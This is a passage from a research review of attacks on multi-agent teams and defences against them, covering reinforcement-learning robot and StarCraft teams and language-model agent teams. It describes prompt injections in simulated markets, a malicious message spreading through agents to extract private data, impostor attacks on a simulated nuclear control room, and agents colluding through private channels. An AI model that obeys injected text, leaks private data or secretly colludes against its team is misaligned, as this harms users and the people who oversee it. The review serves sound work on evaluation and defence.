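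The foraging results show that agents can still be cautious even when they hold beliefs. The study rescales rewards so that 0.40 becomes 0 and 0.74 becomes 1. On this scale, EIR-MAPPO scored only 0.59 without an attacker, compared with 0.97 for MAPPO and 1.00 for BATPAL. Before rescaling, EIR-MAPPO's reward was about 18 per cent lower than MAPPO's. EIR-MAPPO had matched MAPPO in the foraging task in its original paper, which used four agents instead of five.

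BATPAL didn't always perform best. In 11m, a battle with eleven Marines on each side, it won 29 per cent of battles against the attacker trained with EIR-MAPPO, while EIR-MAPPO won 51 per cent. In MMM, a version of BATPAL trained for attacks on three agents won 32 per cent of battles when ACT controlled two agents and none when it controlled three.

In 2s3z, increasing the number of levels from three to four raised BATPAL's win rate against ACT from 16 to 72 per cent. In MMM, the same change raised the win rate only from 87 to 89 per cent. Such a large jump in 2s3z from one extra level may be partly due to luck in training, so the 72 per cent result needs to be repeated before anyone relies on it.

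The belief seems to matter, since BATPAL's win rate against ACT in 2s3z fell to 33 per cent without it. Surprisingly, the win rate was only 34 per cent when the policy received the attacker's true type instead of an estimate. Kazari and Dán explain that the type gives the severity of an attack, not the attacker's exact behaviour. A policy trained with perfect labels may also rely on them too much, while one trained with uncertain estimates has to keep monitoring its teammates' behaviour.

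### Practising with broken teamwork

A different approach is to leave the attacker's goal aside and make the team practise losing contact with its members. Lee and colleagues do this with their interaction-breaking attack, in a training method called IBAL:

1. At the start of each episode, split the team at random into two groups, the smaller with at most half the agents.
2. Hide the groups from each other by setting the most informative observation entries to zero.
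3. With some probability at each step, replace the smaller group's actions with the ones that reveal least about the other group.
4. Raise the upper limit on that probability whenever the team's success rate passes a threshold.

The last step keeps the attack from overwhelming a team that is still learning.

Lee and colleagues trained IBAL teams with QMIX in six SMAC battles and tested the method in foraging and SMACv2 as well. They compared it with eight other versions of QMIX, including WALL, which was trained against Wolfpack attacks. IBAL generally won most often under a range of attacks on observations and actions. When there was no attack, it also did better than the other teams in SMACv2, so the training apparently didn't make it too cautious there.

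WALL and a team trained on gradient attacks often did well against the attacks used in their training but much worse against the interaction-breaking attack. This is good evidence that a team can overfit to its attacker. It is weaker evidence for IBAL, because IBAL was trained against the interaction-breaking attack.

The study also removed soldiers at random. With one soldier disabled, IBAL won 88.4 per cent of battles in 8m, where seven Marines faced eight, and 88.7 per cent in MMM. Replays suggest that two behaviours helped. When one Marine was in trouble, a healthier one moved forward to hold the line. In MMM, injured soldiers walked to a Medivac that the attack had driven away, then returned to the fight.

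IBAL's advantage in this test may depend partly on SMAC, where a dead teammate looks the same as a distant one, so IBAL's training already included many of the observations that a missing teammate produces. The benefit might be smaller on a robot whose sensors can distinguish a broken teammate from one that is not visible.

Hiding entries worked better than adding noise to them, although the evidence is uneven. When Gaussian noise replaced the zeros during training, the win rate with one soldier disabled fell to 78.1 per cent in 8m and 71.9 per cent in MMM. These win rates had standard deviations of 13.3 and 22.1 points over five training runs, so the noise version may simply be less reliable. The difference was much clearer with gradient-based changes, which reduced the win rate in 8m to 38.5 per cent.

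### Limiting sharp reactions

For small changes to observations, a team can train without modelling an attacker's goal at all. ERNIE (2023) adds a penalty for any policy whose choices change sharply when its input changes slightly. In outline, the training loss becomes

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \kappa \, \mathbb{E}_{o}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\| \leq \epsilon} D\big(\pi(\cdot \mid o),\, \pi(\cdot \mid o + \delta)\big)\Big]$$

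where $D$ measures how far apart two sets of action probabilities are and $\kappa$ sets the weight of the penalty. There is still a search for the worst change, but its target is the policy's reaction and not the team's return.

A smooth policy can still choose the wrong action unless its preferred action has a clear lead over the rest. Suppose a robot always takes its most probable action, and its policy gives left a probability of 0.51 and right 0.49. A false reading that swaps these two numbers barely changes the policy, but it makes the robot turn right instead of left.

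*Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (Ahmed, 2026) trains for both. It uses POGEMA, a simulated grid world where robots must reach their own goals without colliding. Four robots move on an 8×8 grid, and all use the same neural network. Each robot sees a 5×5 window with three layers showing obstacles, other robots and a hint towards its goal. If a false reading makes one robot step into another's path, the others can get stuck behind it.

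The first method, Adv-PPO, attacks about 30 per cent of the training observations and adds two smoothness penalties, one for the worst small change and one for a random change. It then keeps the version of the policy that performs best under attack, rather than the one that earns the highest reward without attacks. The training attacks are generated from a frozen copy of the ordinary policy. In early trials that generated them from the current policy as it learned, the policy stopped exploring within a few rounds.

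The second recipe adds MACER, which increases the preferred action's lead over the alternatives. MACER makes several copies of an observation, adds random noise of size $\sigma$ to each, and counts how often the policy still selects the same action. Training continues until that action leads by a set margin.

Ahmed measured the share of robots that reached their goals under 21 attack settings, from gradient attacks to simple sensor noise. In the table, "Afterwards" means a copy of the finished Adv-PPO policy learned the margin in a separate stage.

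| Training | Clean | Mean under attack | Worst setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 95.8% | 73.3% | 2.5% |
| Adv-PPO | 96.7% | 92.4% | 59.2% |
| Adv-PPO with MACER | 95.0% | 94.8% | 77.5% |
| Adv-PPO, MACER afterwards | 57.5% | 61.4% | 0.8% |

The first two methods of robust training barely reduced performance when there was no attack. Adding the margin afterwards failed because the new policy reached situations that the Adv-PPO policy had never visited and so had no good examples to copy there.

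The improvement from 2.5 to 77.5 per cent probably overstates what the training achieved. Ahmed attributes the 2.5 per cent to a one-step gradient attack with a budget of 0.20. But at the same budget, an attack with ten steps and five fresh starts left the ordinary policy with 72.5 per cent, although a longer search would normally do more harm. The gains under the longer search are a safer guide. Both methods together added 10 points at a budget of 0.20 and 33 points at 0.30 (from 42.5 to 75.8 per cent).

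Rounding each observation entry to 0 or 1 would be a much simpler defence, but the study leaves it out because it deliberately adds no processing between sensor and policy. True entries are always 0 or 1, so rounding would undo any change smaller than 0.5, including all the gradient attacks at 0.20 and 0.30. Training would still be useful where a faulty sensor turns a whole entry from 0 to 1, or where true readings can take any value.

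### What a smoothing guarantee covers

Most results in this field are scores against particular attacks. Randomized smoothing offers a guarantee against every sufficiently small change, including ones that nobody has tried. It wraps the policy in a procedure that adds noise to the observation many times and takes the action chosen most often. If that action wins with probability $p_A$, it stays the same for any change of size up to

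$$R = \sigma\, \Phi^{-1}(p_A)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative function. With $\sigma = 0.10$ and a winning probability of 0.9, $R$ is about 0.128. Since $p_A$ comes from a sample of noisy observations, the guarantee holds with high confidence, not certainty.

The size of a change here is the square root of the sum of squared changes to the entries. A robot's window has 75 entries, so Ahmed's average radius of 0.141 for Adv-PPO with MACER allows a change of about 0.016 per entry if all entries change equally. A gradient attack that moves each entry by 0.20 has a size of 1.73, roughly twelve times the radius, so the guarantee does not cover the attacks in the main results.

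The radius also applies only to the wrapped policy, and the robots in the tests ran the policy without the wrapper. Adding the wrapper lowered the success rate in the absence of an attack to about 65 per cent. Ahmed therefore treats the radius as a check on training, not a guarantee about the deployed team.

The radius also doesn't show that an action is good. The policy that learned the margin afterwards had the largest radius, 0.207, but got only 57.5 per cent of robots to their goals on clean observations. The guarantee covers one robot's action for one observation. It doesn't cover a hostile robot that parks in a corridor, because the robots are then observing a real danger accurately.

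### Which teams faced a new attacker?

As the retrained humanoid runner showed, a defence's score means most when an attacker has had the chance to adapt to the finished team.

| Defence and test | Clean | Under attack | Did the attacker adapt to the finished team? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EIR-MAPPO, four Marines against three | About the same as MAPPO | Close to the maximum return of 20 | Yes, a new one for each agent |
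| BATPAL, 2s3z | 98% | 38–72% against six attackers from outside its training | Not stated for three, no for the others |
| IBAL, 8m and MMM | Best of the teams in SMACv2 | 88.4% and 88.7% with one soldier disabled | No, attackers came from new random seeds |
| Adv-PPO with MACER, path finding | 95.0% | 77.5% in the worst setting | Yes for gradient attacks, with no learned attacker |

EIR-MAPPO passed the hardest kind of test in a battle where the loyal Marines matched the enemy in number, but in 2s3z it won only 20 per cent of its games against the attacker it had trained with. The battles differ in more than the number of units on each side, but the drop is large enough that a good result on one map shouldn't count as evidence for the method in general.

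BATPAL and IBAL report the broader test results, and both make a convincing case for training against varied attackers. Neither has been tested the way EIR-MAPPO was on its own map. On 2s3z, that test would mean freezing five trained BATPAL teams and training 25 attackers, one for each of the five agents in each team. Until someone does this, BATPAL's 38 per cent is the more cautious figure to plan with, and even that could be too high.

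## How are teams of language-model agents tested under attack?

The teams described so far all learned their task in a simulator, and some practised there against attackers. Teams of language-model agents are usually built from models that are already trained. A large language model is a neural network that has learned from vast amounts of text to continue a passage and follow written instructions. A developer turns copies of such a model into a team by giving each a prompt with its role and goal, and the agents coordinate by sending each other text. The simulator scores the outcome, but most of these tests do not use that score as a reward to train the agents, and their weights stay the same.

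A language-model agent receives its instructions, observations and messages as text, so an attacker can put a sentence in an observation that the model may treat as an instruction. Security researchers call this prompt injection, and it has no close parallel in StarCraft II. The attacker needs no gradients or access to the model's weights, only somewhere to place the text, such as a product description or a shared notice board.

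### A market with dishonest sellers

Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, simulate a market in which some agents buy for customers and others sell for businesses. The two sides want different things, so this is a mixed-motive setting and not a team. In the restaurant version, a customer wants one to three dishes and one or two amenities, such as live music. The buying agent searches, questions sellers, collects offers and pays. Its instructions are to maximise the customer's utility:

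$$U = V \times F - P$$

$P$ is the price. $F$ is 1 if the purchase includes everything the customer asked for, and 0 otherwise. $V$ is twice the average price of the requested dishes. If the dishes cost $11 on average, a complete order at $10 is worth $22 - 10 = 12$. If the customer also asked for live music and the restaurant has none, the same order is worth −10 because $F$ is 0.

The attacker is a business that writes a dishonest description of itself. Bansal and colleagues compared an honest description with five dishonest ones, which ranged from invented awards to prompt injections, text posing as a system instruction. They counted how many of three possible payments the business received. In these October 2025 tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was practically unaffected. With GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the average mostly stayed below one payment, although the stronger injection raised Gemini's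 to 1.6 in the restaurant market. With GPT-4o and two small open models, injections often sent every payment to the attacker.

Payments measure the attacker's gain, which can differ from the customer's loss. If the dishonest restaurant meets the request at a fair price, the customer loses nothing.

A seller could also exploit the buyers without lying. Every model chose the first offer it received in 60 to 100 per cent of cases, so a fast seller with a poor offer could beat a slow one with a good offer. This tactic resembles an adversarial policy, since replying quickly is an ordinary, permitted action. Lengthening the list of search results from three to 100 also reduced total customer utility, by 4.3 per cent with GPT-4o and by 65.4 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4. A seller who registered dozens of irrelevant businesses might get a similar effect, though the study didn't test this.

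A message that agents pass on to each other can do more damage than a false description in the market, which reaches each buyer directly. Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) describes a closed internal platform where more than 100 agents post, trade and exchange messages for their owners. In one test, a single malicious message passed through all six agents in a group and extracted private data from each. Microsoft contrasts the market, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 was nearly immune to injection, with the network, where even GPT-5 struggled. That comparison changes both the model and the setting, so it can't show how much of the difference comes from the network. The six-agent result is also a single case, which doesn't establish how often such a message would spread.

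### A shared workspace

*Terrarium* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) studies cooperative teams that communicate through blackboards, shared logs that members can read and add to. In the main task, ten agents schedule meetings in ten hourly slots. Each agent has private preferences about times and which meetings matter most. A joint score measures how well the schedule suits the whole team, on a scale from 0 for the worst result found by search to 100 for the best.

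The attacker was either a hostile team member that could post misleading messages or an outsider that tampered with the team's communication up to three times. All the agents ran on GPT-4.1-mini.

| Attack | Joint score | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.8 ± 9.0 | – |
| One hostile member | 81.7 ± 9.6 | 0.1 |
| Messages poisoned once | 80.8 ± 7.8 | 1.0 |
| Messages poisoned twice | 80.6 ± 8.9 | 1.2 |
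| Messages poisoned three times | 79.1 ± 5.4 | 2.7 |

The paper's discussion of the results calls the effect weak, which is more accurate than its claim elsewhere that a single hostile agent is enough to misalign the whole system. A loss of 0.1 points doesn't support that claim. If each figure averages 30 runs and the ± values are standard deviations, even the largest loss is only about 1.4 standard errors. The losses grow with each further poisoning, so a longer attack might have a clear effect.

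The scoring may also miss some of the harm attacks cause. In the clean tests, Nakamura and colleagues left out runs in which the agents failed to make all their decisions. If they did the same under attack, the average would omit any run in which the attack stopped the team from finishing its schedule.

Two other attacks on the same team succeeded every time. In one, an agent revealed another agent's private information despite instructions in its prompt not to. In the other, which was run 30 times, the attacker filled the agents' context (the text that a model can take in at once) until the system returned an error. The joint score has no term for privacy, so it doesn't reflect the first attack.

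In February 2026, a largely overlapping group used the same framework to study collusion, in which some members secretly pursue a goal of their own. Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Colosseum*, measure it as regret:

$$F(\mathbf{x}^{\star}) - F(\tilde{\mathbf{x}}_S, \bar{\mathbf{x}}_{-S}) \geq \Delta$$

Here $F$ is the joint score, $\mathbf{x}^{\star}$ is the solution the team reaches in normal operation, $\tilde{\mathbf{x}}_S$ is the suspected group's choices, and $\bar{\mathbf{x}}_{-S}$ is everyone else's choices. If the team normally scores 82 and the group's choices lower the score to 74, the regret is 8, and the group counts as collusive for any threshold $\Delta$ up to 8.

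In one study, two agents were given a private channel but were not told to collude. Most of the nineteen models tested showed some tendency to collude, but agents often planned it in their messages and then chose ordinary actions, which the study calls "collusion on paper". A tester who read only the messages would therefore overestimate the damage. The score alone would not reveal these failed attempts, and a lower score would not prove collusion, because two honest agents who coordinate badly would lower it too.

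Games about shared resources would suit tests of a team with a greedy member. In GovSim, introduced in *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024), agents fish from the same lake and must leave enough fish for the stock to recover. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the game with its five original scores: survival time, survival rate, total gain, inequality and over-usage. Inequality is useful here because total gain includes a thief's catch and so can hide the theft. A variant in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) gives one agent the right to seize everything that remains. The rules therefore allow a very harmful action, but an agent with this power isn't necessarily an attacker.

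### A control room under pressure

*NRT-Bench* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, June 2026) tests a team of five agents that runs a simulated nuclear power plant. A senior operator commands, three others control parts of the plant, and a safety adviser reviews decisions. The simulator tracks six critical safety functions, and an attack succeeds if the plant loses any of them. This is a cleaner measure than asking another language model whether a conversation looks dangerous.

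The attacker works from outside and can send up to ten messages, for example by posing as a regulator, a manager or a supplier. After each message, it receives a short summary of what happened and can adapt. In one experiment, Lee and colleagues replayed the same 149 recorded attacks against teams built from four different models. In a second, they tested two of these models in 574 sessions each, generating attacks separately for each model.

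| Model | Recorded attacks | Separately generated attacks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 11.4% | 23.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.7% | 37.5% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 12.1% | – |
| Qwen3.5 35B | 11.4% | – |

Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest rate against recorded attacks but the higher of the two rates against separately generated ones. This fits the earlier lesson that a defence should be tested against an attacker that can adapt to it. However, the two experiments also used different selections of attacks, so adaptation may not explain the whole gap. The paper is also inconsistent about whether the second set of attacks was separately generated, because a table caption describes them as replayed.

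These rates count every session in which the plant loses a safety function. To interpret them fairly, readers need the failure rate without an attacker from the same starting conditions, especially because half of the sessions in the second experiment begin with a coolant leak.

Lee and colleagues emphasise that the four models failed on different attacks. Of the 149 recorded sessions, 50 defeated at least one model and none defeated all four. But failures this rare would seldom coincide anyway. If the models failed independently at the rates in the table, about 55 sessions would defeat at least one model and practically none would defeat all four, so the actual failures overlap slightly more than independent failures would.

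The paper proposes a panel of different models as a defence, where any model can veto an action. In theory, the panel would have blocked all 50 successful attacks, which Lee and colleagues call an upper bound. But each model ran with only one random seed, and might have failed on different sessions in a second run. If luck explains most of the differences in where the models failed, four copies of one model could do almost as well as four different ones.

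The safety adviser had very different effects on the two models. With the plant in its normal state and all other safeguards on, adding the adviser reduced the attackers' success rate against GPT-5.4-mini from 20.8 to 1.4 per cent. Against Claude Haiku 4.5, the rate rose from 33.3 to 43.1 per cent, and in the logs the adviser approved many requests from impostors that the GPT version vetoed. With 72 sessions per condition, the fall is far too large to be due to chance, but the rise is only about 1.2 standard errors. It seems safe to conclude that the adviser's value depends on the model behind it, but the evidence that it made the Claude team worse is weak.

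### Does a chain, a flat group or a hierarchy lose least?

Two large studies compare team structures. A flat group did better than a chain in both, but a hierarchy came first in one and did no better than a chain in the other. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, made one team member faulty, either by rewriting its prompt so that it made hard-to-notice mistakes or by inserting errors into its messages. The teams wrote code, solved maths problems, translated sentences and judged texts.

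In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) disrupted the messages between healthy agents. The faults they introduced, such as lost, late or incomplete messages, imitate accidents, so they are closer to a random-noise baseline than to an attack. The study covers more than 29,000 runs on 100 tasks.

| Structure | Average drop with one faulty member (Huang and colleagues) | Success rate under message faults (Zhou and colleagues) |
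|---|---|---|
| Chain | 23.7% | 3.3% |
| Flat group | 10.5% | 53.0% |
| Hierarchy | 5.5% | 3.2% |

The hierarchy's two results seem to depend on whether the deciding agent has a second source for the information it needs. In both of Huang and colleagues' hierarchies, a senior agent reviews the others' work. In one of them, it compares the answers of two debaters, so it still has a good answer if one debater is faulty. In Zhou and colleagues' study, nearly all of the flat group's advantage appeared when a fault hit the message carrying evidence to the final checking or deciding agent. If that message never arrived, the flat group's success rate was about 66.5 percentage points higher than the other structures', because the evidence could arrive by another route. When faults hit earlier messages, the structures differed by less than 0.7 points.

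So the label "hierarchy" predicts little about how a team will perform under attack. A team needs a spare route for its evidence, much as the robots in the Escape Room needed a spare member. The spare route doesn't protect the team if an attacker can corrupt every route, and Zhou and colleagues found that recovery failed when the same fault reached all the routes.

Another weakness of Huang and colleagues' result for hierarchies is that, in both hierarchies, the faulty agent was always a debater or a solver, never the agent above it. In a chain and in a flat group, coding scores fell further when they made a more senior agent faulty than when they made a junior one faulty (to 22.0 instead of 26.8 in the chain). A faulty judge might well lower a hierarchy's scores further too. The paper's conclusion also gives drops of 12.1 and 9.2 per cent for hierarchies, not 5.5, so the ranking of team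 structures is more dependable than the sizes of the drops.

*ResMAS* (2026) also found that teams withstood random agent failures better when they had more members and more links. But extra links could make a team more vulnerable to a harmful message that spreads from agent to agent, since each link gives the message another path.

Having agents check each other's work also helped. One chain of coding agents scored 76.2 without errors and 43.3 with a faulty coder. When Huang and colleagues told every agent to challenge doubtful messages and added an inspector to correct them, the score rose to 75.0, recovering 96 per cent of the loss. However, the faulty coder did not adapt to the new checks, and the control-room adviser example shows that an attacker can deceive a checking agent too.

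Some inserted errors improved the result. An obvious mistake made another agent ask for a correction, and the rewrite also fixed a bug that was already there. Testers should therefore expect a few attacks to improve results, as Standen and colleagues found with altered messages.

### Which measures carry over?

Comparing clean and attacked scores works unchanged for language-model teams, as do regret, success rates and separate counts of safety failures. A noise baseline is also possible but needs a new form. For an attack that sends a false message, the baseline could be a harmless message of the same length, sent to the same agent at the same time.

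The usual perturbation budget does not suit language because the number of changed words is a poor measure of an attack's strength. Deleting the word "not" can reverse an instruction, while rewriting a whole paragraph may leave its meaning intact. These studies limit the attacker in other ways. NRT-Bench allows ten messages, Terrarium counts poisonings, and Huang and colleagues set the share of messages with errors and the share of faulty lines in each of those messages. Smoothing guarantees of the kind described for path-finding robots have no direct equivalent here because they rely on a numerical distance between inputs.

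Testers can rarely repeat the training run, because everyone tests the same finished model. Instead, they can repeat each attack with new random seeds, reworded prompts and different models. Agents usually don't learn in the simulator, but there are exceptions. In *CONSCIENTIA* (2026), 150 agents travel through a simulated New York while 100 others try to talk them into detours past billboards. The researchers retrain agents on records of earlier rounds, which is closer to the adversarial training described in the previous section.

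Resilience needs the most care. *ResMAS* and Huang and colleagues use the word for performance while a fault is present, which this report calls robustness. A false message remains in the agents' context after an attack ends, and on Microsoft Research's platform one agent added an attacker's text to its own standing instructions. To measure how much of the lasting damage comes from what the agents have stored, a tester could restart the team once with its records intact and once with them erased, then compare the results.

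### How quickly do these results age?

Huang and colleagues used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, so their figures are out of date. The market and workspace tests date from October 2025. NRT-Bench is newer, but its two commercial models are small, low-cost versions, although the paper calls them "frontier". None of these studies tested the leading models of October 2026, so their success rates are not reliable estimates for those models.

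Findings about team structure may last longer. Zhou and colleagues took tasks that had failed under message faults and changed one thing at a time. Switching to a flat group rescued 19.3 to 27.0 per cent of them, while switching to another language model rescued only 0.2 to 4.5 per cent. Even a better model can't use evidence that never reaches it, though it might be better at recognising a lie, which these accidental faults don't test.

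## Have attacks learned in simulation worked on physical robots?

Every attack described so far took place in software. Even the hardware test of PIMbot used simulated robots and only moved their neural networks onto a robot's computer. In 2023, two research groups each trained an attack without using the robots and then tested it on a team of physical robots. Both attacks did some harm, but the tests used tiny robots indoors. One study used ten trials per method, and the other averaged its results over three episodes.

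### Measuring influence in one direction

In adversarial minority influence (AMI), an attack by Li, Guo and colleagues, the attacker controls one team member and trains against teammates whose policies are frozen. An attacker rewarded only for the team's failure gets little guidance about which of its moves affected which teammate, so AMI adds a bonus for influencing them.

The attacker can't read the victims' policies, so it trains a network to predict each victim's next action from the current state and all agents' current actions. Once deployed, the attacker uses its own observations.

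The usual measure of influence is mutual information. Here it is the amount by which knowing the attacker's action $a^\alpha$ reduces the uncertainty about victim $i$'s next action $\hat{a}_i$. All the terms also depend on the state and the victims' current actions, which the formula leaves out for brevity:

$$I(a^\alpha; \hat{a}_i) = H(\hat{a}_i) - H(\hat{a}_i \mid a^\alpha)$$

$H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. It is 0 bits when the next action is certain and 1 bit when two actions are equally likely.

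Li and colleagues argue that the second term misleads the attacker, because it gives a higher score whenever the attacker's action makes a victim's action easy to predict. Since the victims' policies are frozen, the attacker can most easily raise the score by fitting its own behaviour to what the victims already do, which leaves their behaviour unchanged.

The second term also penalises some useful attacks. Suppose a robot can either join its group or follow the attacker, and the attacker turns left or right equally often. A predictable robot always joins the group after a left turn and follows the attacker after a right turn. An undecided robot is equally likely to do either after either turn.

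| | $H(\hat{a}_i)$ | $H(\hat{a}_i \mid a^\alpha)$ | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictable robot | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Undecided robot | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |

Both robots follow the attacker half the time, but the attacker's mutual information score is zero for the undecided one. AMI keeps only the first term, which is the same for both robots.

Used alone, that term would reward the attacker for making victims act at random, since entropy is highest when all actions are equally likely. Random behaviour is often not the most harmful kind. AMI therefore gives each victim a target action $a_i^\tau$ and rewards the attacker for bringing the victim's predicted behaviour closer to it. When agents choose from a list of moves, the bonus is

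$$I_i = -\big\|\, \bar{p}_i - \mathbf{1}(a_i^\tau) \,\big\|_1$$

Here $\bar{p}_i$ holds the predicted probabilities of victim $i$'s next moves, averaged over the actions the attacker might take, and $\mathbf{1}(a_i^\tau)$ puts all the probability on the target move. If the target move has a predicted probability of 0.2, the bonus is −1.6, and raising that probability to 0.6 raises the bonus to −0.8. The attacker's full reward is $r^\alpha + \lambda \sum_i I_i$, where $r^\alpha$ is its reward for harming the team and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the bonus.

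### Picking the worst joint target

A separate learner, the "targeted adversarial oracle", takes the full state as input and picks a target action for every victim at each step. It receives the attacker's reward $r^\alpha$ and is needed only during training.

The oracle has to choose the victims' target actions together because the harm depends on their combination. In a StarCraft battle with ten Marines against eleven, the oracle encouraged some victims to go north while others went east. The team arrived in two groups, and the first group met the enemy's full fire alone. Later the oracle encouraged the victims to shoot at different enemies. It gave definite target actions to two Marines that responded strongly to the attacker, and less definite ones to a third that responded less.

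How the oracle learns is less clear. In the equation for its value function, the choice of target affects neither the reward nor the next state, because the oracle does nothing in the game. For a fixed attacker, every target therefore has the same value. A target can matter only by changing what the attacker learns later, which the equation doesn't capture.

The targets seem to help in practice. When Li and colleagues removed parts of the method in two tasks, a StarCraft battle and a six-agent HalfCheetah, the attack became weaker each time. Restoring the misleading term in HalfCheetah made the attack weaker than an ordinary adversarial policy with no influence bonus. Using ordinary mutual information as the bonus also often made the attack weaker than using no bonus, and a larger weight weakened it further. These results support their argument about one-way influence fairly directly.

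AMI beat four other attacks in 10 of 12 simulated tasks, of which six were in StarCraft II and six in Multi-Agent MuJoCo. Part of AMI's lead may come from tuning, because its weight $\lambda$ differed between tasks and the ordinary adversarial policy has no such weight to adjust.

### Ten robots, one of them hostile

For the physical test, Li and colleagues scattered ten e-puck2s, which are small wheeled robots, around an indoor arena. The robots had to gather, a task the team had learned in simulation. One robot ran the attacker's policy, which had also been trained in simulation and then frozen, and the other nine ran the team's policies. The attacker's reward was the distance between all the robots.

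Each attack had ten physical trials. AMI's average score was 5.43 higher than the best rival's, and its lead over each of the four rivals was statistically significant (paired t-test, p < 0.05). Photographs of the final positions show that, under the rival attacks, the nine victims gathered as usual while the attacker drove away alone. Under AMI, one victim left the others and gathered with the attacker.

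The score doesn't measure this difference well, because it includes the attacker's own distance from the team. Suppose $N$ robots end up in two tight groups, with $k$ robots in one and $N-k$ in the other. The number of pairs that the gap separates is

$$k(N-k)$$

| Robots, including the attacker | Attacker alone | Attacker with one follower |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 pairs | 16 pairs |
| 4 | 3 pairs | 4 pairs |
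| 3 | 2 pairs | 2 pairs |

With ten robots and a fixed distance between the groups, luring one victim raises the score by 78 per cent. With three robots, luring one doesn't raise the score, so the score doesn't show whether the attacker lured a victim or drove off alone.

Distance complicates the comparison even with ten robots. An attacker that stops alone two metres away scores $9 \times 2 = 18$, while one that lures a follower but stops 1.1 metres away scores $16 \times 1.1 = 17.6$. The 5.43 points could therefore come partly from where the attacker stopped, and the photographs are better evidence that it misled any other robot.

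Measuring only the distances between victims would solve the problem. The nine victims form 36 pairs. The gap separates none of these pairs if the attacker leaves alone, and 8 if it takes one victim along. With two victims and one attacker, the count would rise from 0 to 1, so this measure also works for small teams.

Li and colleagues call AMI the first successful attack on real robot swarms, but eight of the nine victims still gathered in the photographed run. The run shows that an attacker trained in simulation can use its movements alone to mislead a physical robot, though the damage was far smaller than the collapse that the same kind of attack caused in some StarCraft battles.

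The simulated results come from five random seeds, but the paper doesn't specify whether the ten physical trials used one trained attacker or several. If they used one, the t-test shows only that this attacker beat its rivals, and another training run might produce a weaker one. The text also doesn't report how the physical team performed without an attack, so it is hard to judge whether 5.43 points is a large loss.

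### Defended teams on the same robots

*Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Mutual Information Regularization* (2023), which shares authors with the AMI study, tested defences on the gathering task. Ten e-puck2 robots moved in an arena two metres square. The researchers trained the team and its attackers in simulation, then ran them on the robots without further training.

Their defence, MIR3, does not train against an attacker. It subtracts a penalty from the team's reward at every step:

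$$r_t - \lambda\, I(\mathbf{h}_t; \mathbf{a}_t)$$

Here $\mathbf{h}_t$ is what the agents have observed and done so far, and $\mathbf{a}_t$ is what they do next. A robot whose actions depend less on its history should react less to a hostile teammate, but it still has to respond to its surroundings. In one StarCraft test, a penalty weight above 0.0005 ruined the team's performance both with and without an attacker.

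On the robots, the MIR3 team gathered without following the attacker and earned an average reward 14.29 per cent higher than the next-best team's. Four other defences did worse, with at least one robot misled. The undefended team, trained with MADDPG, failed to gather at all.

That failure may not be due to the attacker. The researchers blame "real-world uncertainties" and write that several robots malfunctioned, which had not happened in simulation. A physical run with ten loyal robots would show whether the undefended team could gather without an attacker. Without such a run, we can't rule out that part of MIR3's advantage comes from coping better with friction and faulty sensing.

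MIR3, the best defence in both settings, also behaved differently on hardware. In simulation, the MIR3 robots chased the attacker as it fled, although they had never trained against an attacker. The physical robots gathered but did not pursue it. The researchers attribute this difference to collisions, friction, and inaccurate sensing and movement.

### Learning an attack from recordings

AMI needs a simulator where the attacker can practise against the team. *Hijacking Robot Teams Through Adversarial Communication* (Wu, Ye and colleagues, 2023) presents an attack that learns from recordings instead. It targets teams whose members send each other 16-bit messages. The attacker sits between sender and receiver, sees every agent's observations and messages, and can flip any bit in a message.

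The recordings contain observations, messages and actions, but no rewards. The attack uses them as follows:

1. **Imitate the team.** As in AdapAM, the attacker trains a substitute for each agent. It adds a little noise to the recorded inputs so that the substitute also behaves sensibly in nearby situations.
2. **Infer the reward.** It assumes that a trained team usually does what earns reward, so anything unusual probably costs the team something.
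3. **Look ahead.** It trains a critic to estimate how much of this inferred harm will follow from the team's actions in a given situation.
4. **Choose the bits.** It trains a network to flip the bits that should cause the most future harm, with a penalty for each flip.

The inferred reward for the attacker is

$$R_{\text{adv}} = -\frac{1}{N} \sum_j \ln \pi_j^{\text{sub}}(a_j \mid o_j, m_j)$$

where $\pi_j^{\text{sub}}$ is the substitute for agent $j$, $o_j$ is the agent's observation and $m_j$ the messages it received. An action to which the substitute gives a probability of 0.9 contributes about 0.1 to the sum. One with a probability of 0.05 contributes 3.0.

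To choose the bits by gradient methods, the attacker needs a smooth version of a flip. For a message bit $m$, Wu and colleagues write the altered bit as

$$m' = \delta(1-m) + (1-\delta)m$$

The bit flips if $\delta = 1$ and stays the same if $\delta = 0$. During training, $\delta$ can also take values in between, so the attacker can calculate how a small change in $\delta$ would affect a substitute's action and the critic's estimate.

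The weakest assumption is that unusual behaviour is harmful, since it could be a better way to do the task that the team did not learn in training. The critic also learns from recordings of a team that was not under attack, so it must estimate the results of actions that the team rarely or never took. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that a more accurate method of inferring the reward might help.

They tested the attack on three particle tasks:

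- **Predator-capture-prey:** agents that can see the prey send its location to "capture" agents, which see nothing and rely entirely on messages.
- **Predator-prey with limited sight:** four predators see the prey only when it is close, and tell each other where it is.
- **Speaker-listener:** the task described earlier, here with coloured landmarks.

In simulation, the learned attack did more damage than random flips, however many bits were flipped. In the speaker-listener task, the version that did the most harm per flip changed only about 8 per cent of the bits, or roughly one per message. Random flips hardly affected the predators with limited sight, which could rely on their own observations instead.

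### How can a reward fall by 201 per cent?

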